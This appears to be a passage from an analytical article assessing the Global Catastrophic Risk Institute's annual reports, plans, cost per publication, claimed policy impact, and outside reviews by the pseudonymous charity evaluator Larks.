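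GCRI described 2020 as a "reasonably productive year" under difficult conditions. It was more confident about 2021, calling it a "good year" and saying its productivity had risen. Total output did rise, from seven publications to nine, but the budget grew by a third over the same period, so output per dollar hardly changed.

GCRI called 2022 productive too, but the report opens with an "unexpected turn". Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a summer of extreme weather and the collapse of FTX had all put catastrophic risk in the news. GCRI concluded that the field had grown without producing many people who could explain such events to the public, and that GCRI's breadth suited it to the job. It expected the work to bring problems, including online harassment, and had not made a final decision on whether to take it on. GCRI described 2023 as a quiet time in which its two founders had chosen to "reinvest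 in ourselves" and reconsider their direction.

Baum was much more self-critical in the 2024 letter. He pointed out that even GCRI's peak of five people was small for a decade-old organization. He still thought that a "siloed environment", in which funders and researchers preferred work on single risks, had made things harder. But he said GCRI could have done a lot differently, and that much of his recent work on the organization consisted of things he "should have done a long time ago". He did not specify whether he meant fundraising, hiring, publicity or the choice of research. He also did not ask for donations in this report, which may have made it easier to be frank.

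Baum wrote that GCRI had considered disbanding. He decided to continue mainly because he still saw a need for an independent institute that works across the risks. He had used the same argument for expansion in 2018. The need is a good reason for someone to do cross-risk work, but it does not show that one person can do enough of it to matter, or that Baum could not do it equally well inside a larger organization. He also wrote that a very small organization can change course quickly, which was his only point about GCRI as it was at the time. He acknowledged that even if GCRI continued, it might not succeed and the world might not be safe.

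### Plans and results

GCRI published its plans, so readers can check some of these judgements. The two topics it neglected in 2019 were the aftermath of a catastrophe and nanotechnology. It had wanted to study how well survivors of a catastrophe would fare, and had planned to ask whether nanotechnology, as a long-term technology, deserved more than the "near-zero" attention it was getting. Since GCRI's choice of work depended on what donors would fund, a topic that almost nobody cared about was the most likely to be dropped.

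GCRI said at the end of 2019 that both topics were still important. Later publications on refuges from pandemics and on public health in a nuclear winter are relevant to how people would survive a catastrophe. None of the publications listed from 2019 to 2024 is about nanotechnology.

The plans for 2021 make a better test, because GCRI itself judged the results "broadly consistent" with them.

| Planned for 2021 | Reported at the end of 2021 |
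|---|---|
| Continue policy outreach | Work on two sets of AI standards |
| Use concern about the pandemic to promote action on other risks | No such effort reported |
| Run at least one more advising round | The largest round so far |
| Substantial research on AI ethics and governance | Nine publications on AI |
| Research on estimating risks and on cross-risk questions | No publications |
| Work with more outside collaborators and hire one or more of the best full-time | Twelve Fellows, and a full-time post for Andrea Owe |

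GCRI's verdict was fair for most of the plan. For example, it had promised to hire from among its collaborators, and Owe had been one. Most of the planned work that GCRI did not do extended beyond AI, including the cross-risk research that was its reason for existing. GCRI acknowledged that the details had depended partly on which projects received funding.

GCRI then said that its results had matched its plans, and cited this as a reason for some confidence in its plans for 2022. Those plans turned out less well. GCRI had intended to start outreach on how corporations govern AI, but reported none. It had hoped to expand its advising programme, but the programme shrank. Outreach on nuclear weapons, which had been only a possibility, became GCRI's main public activity after Russia invaded Ukraine.

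The plan for public engagement in 2023 was looser. GCRI wanted to comment on major events such as the war, in the press and on social media, and to propose practical ways to reduce the risks. According to liveforever.club, its outreach in 2023 included commentary articles and public presentations on urban design and climate change. GCRI had therefore begun to address the public, but partly on subjects not closely related to nuclear war. The 2024 report lists five research publications and no articles, talks or interviews for the public.

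The most likely reason is that GCRI lost half its team just as the plan was due to start. It may also have postponed the plan rather than abandoned it, since it returned to public commentary in 2025.

### The claim of cost-effectiveness

In the companion post to the 2018 report, Baum cited GCRI's papers and its outreach in Congress as evidence of "an unusually cost-effective operation". The report supported the claim by quoting "one outside analysis", which had called GCRI's budget "shockingly low considering their productivity".

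The analyst, whom GCRI did not name, was Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer of AI safety charities. In *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks (2019) compared the job to that of a securities analyst who writes for donors instead of investors. The quoted words come from the review for 2017, when GCRI spent about $117,000. Larks was a fairly independent judge, with friends at several other organizations in that review but none at GCRI.

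Dividing each year's stated budget by the number of publications gives a rough check on the claim. The last column leaves out popular essays and forum posts.

| Year | Budget | Publications | Cost per publication | Cost without essays and posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $140,000 | 6 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| 2019 | $250,000 | 5 | $50,000 | $63,000 |
| 2020 | $300,000 | 7 | $43,000 | $60,000 |
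| 2021 | $400,000 | 9 | $44,000 | $50,000 |
| 2022 | $350,000 | 9 | $39,000 | $70,000 |

GCRI's cost per paper was artificially low in 2018 because Baum's reduced pay subsidized the work. This makes GCRI look much less efficient in later years, but paying people properly raises the cost of a paper without making anyone less productive.

The counts are also unreliable. Larks discussed nine GCRI papers in the review for 2018, which would bring the cost down to about $16,000 per paper. A forum post counts as one publication, the same as GCRI's 2024 survey of 168 scientists on the origin of COVID-19. Every item on the 2021 list had several authors, many of them from outside GCRI, whose time may have cost the institute nothing. Publication delays also distort the yearly figures.

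GCRI's budgets also paid for work other than research. In 2019 GCRI wrote that the main expense of its first advising programme was a $150 telephone subscription. That figure excludes staff time, which came from the same budget as the papers. Research will therefore appear more expensive in years with more advising or policy work.

Even a perfect count would measure only how much research GCRI produced, not whether that research made catastrophes less likely or less harmful, which was GCRI's goal. A paper that nobody acts on does neither, however cheap it was to produce. The figures support the modest claim that GCRI produced a respectable amount of research for very little money in 2018.

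### The claimed effect on US policy

The 2018 report's claim of a "tangible impact" on US discussions of AI and national security is harder to check, because a reader would need to know what officials thought before and after they talked to GCRI, and who else was advising them. GCRI wrote that it had also helped other people in the field join these discussions. If officials did become more concerned about unintended consequences, some of the credit may belong to those people.

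A year later, GCRI explained that much outreach happens in private conversations and "cannot be reported in full", especially in public. This is a reasonable explanation for withholding names, since an official may speak openly only in confidence. But GCRI could have given the number of meetings, as it did for its advising sessions, or the kinds of office involved.

Some donors may have learned more. Larks wrote in 2018 that GCRI had shared confidential considerations that might have affected the review's conclusion. It is unknown whether they concerned Congress. Such private evidence can help a donor decide, but other readers can't assess it.

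### What Larks and others thought

Larks published a review every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks read the papers each organization had produced that year, judged how much they helped with AI safety, and compared them with the organization's budget. Larks then decided where to donate and printed the decision in a simple cipher, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. GCRI and most of the other organizations saw drafts of the early reviews.

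This method worked against GCRI in two ways. Larks concentrated on AI and warned that this was unfair to organizations that also studied other risks. The reviews also gave little credit for outreach, because Larks thought that governments would adopt useful AI policies only after leading AI researchers agreed on the danger, and that appeals to the general public probably did harm. The reviews therefore provide evidence about GCRI's AI papers but hardly any about its work in Congress.

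The first review, for 2016, was favourable. Larks singled out a paper arguing that talk of an AI "arms race" could damage a culture of safety, and credited it with changing the reviewer's thinking. Larks also doubted that people in the AI industry would have written GCRI's papers if GCRI had not. Baum had described dealing with stakeholders as one of GCRI's strengths, but Larks found this hard to judge from outside. Larks decided to donate to GCRI, but less than to each of two larger institutes.

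In the review for 2017, Larks praised the first survey of projects to build artificial general intelligence as huge and informative, but wanted a clearer distinction between strong and weak projects. Larks was more critical of other papers. For example, GCRI had proposed reconciling people worried about near-term AI with those worried about long-term AI, and Larks could not see why either side would agree. Larks still chose GCRI for one of that year's two "significant" donations.

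In 2018 Larks was again impressed by how much GCRI produced for its budget, and thought its paper on the long-term future of civilization could become the standard reference on the subject. Larks also criticized the papers on misinformation about AI for taking nearly all their examples of bad actors from the political right. Larks compared GCRI with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which also worked on many risks and had a budget of around $1 million. Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less in total, and decided to donate to GCRI for a third time. This comparison with a similar organization supports Baum's claim better than any figure for cost per paper.

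Larks also noted that Baum seemed to have done most of the 2018 work himself, and warned that small organizations often become less productive as they grow, because their early output depends on unusually committed founders. The later rise in cost per publication fits this warning, though better pay would also have raised it.

Adam Gleave, who had won a lottery among donors for the right to allocate their pooled donations, gave money to GCRI as well. Gleave liked its research on nuclear war but advised it to aim for quality over quantity. GCRI told Larks that it had already made changes to do this. The caution GCRI regretted in its 2019 admission was therefore partly what a donor had asked for.

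By the 2020 review, Larks was mostly summarizing GCRI's papers instead of judging them, but also reported Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's citation count. For 2016 to 2020, it ranked GCRI second and the Cambridge centre third among organizations in "meta" AI safety, which covers topics such as strategy and governance rather than technical methods. Citations show that other researchers noticed the work, which a list of papers cannot, but they don't measure its effect on governments or companies. In the 2021 review, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organization covered.

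Larks may also have influenced the form of GCRI's reports. Larks's 2016 review advised every such charity to publish a short document each December setting out its goals for the coming year and how well it had met its previous ones. GCRI saw a draft of that review and began its series two years later. It never published the simple table of income and spending over three years that the review also recommended, which would have answered many of the questions about its finances.

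No outside review of GCRI's work since 2021 appears to exist. The closest thing is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grant, which suggests that some assessors still thought GCRI worth supporting.
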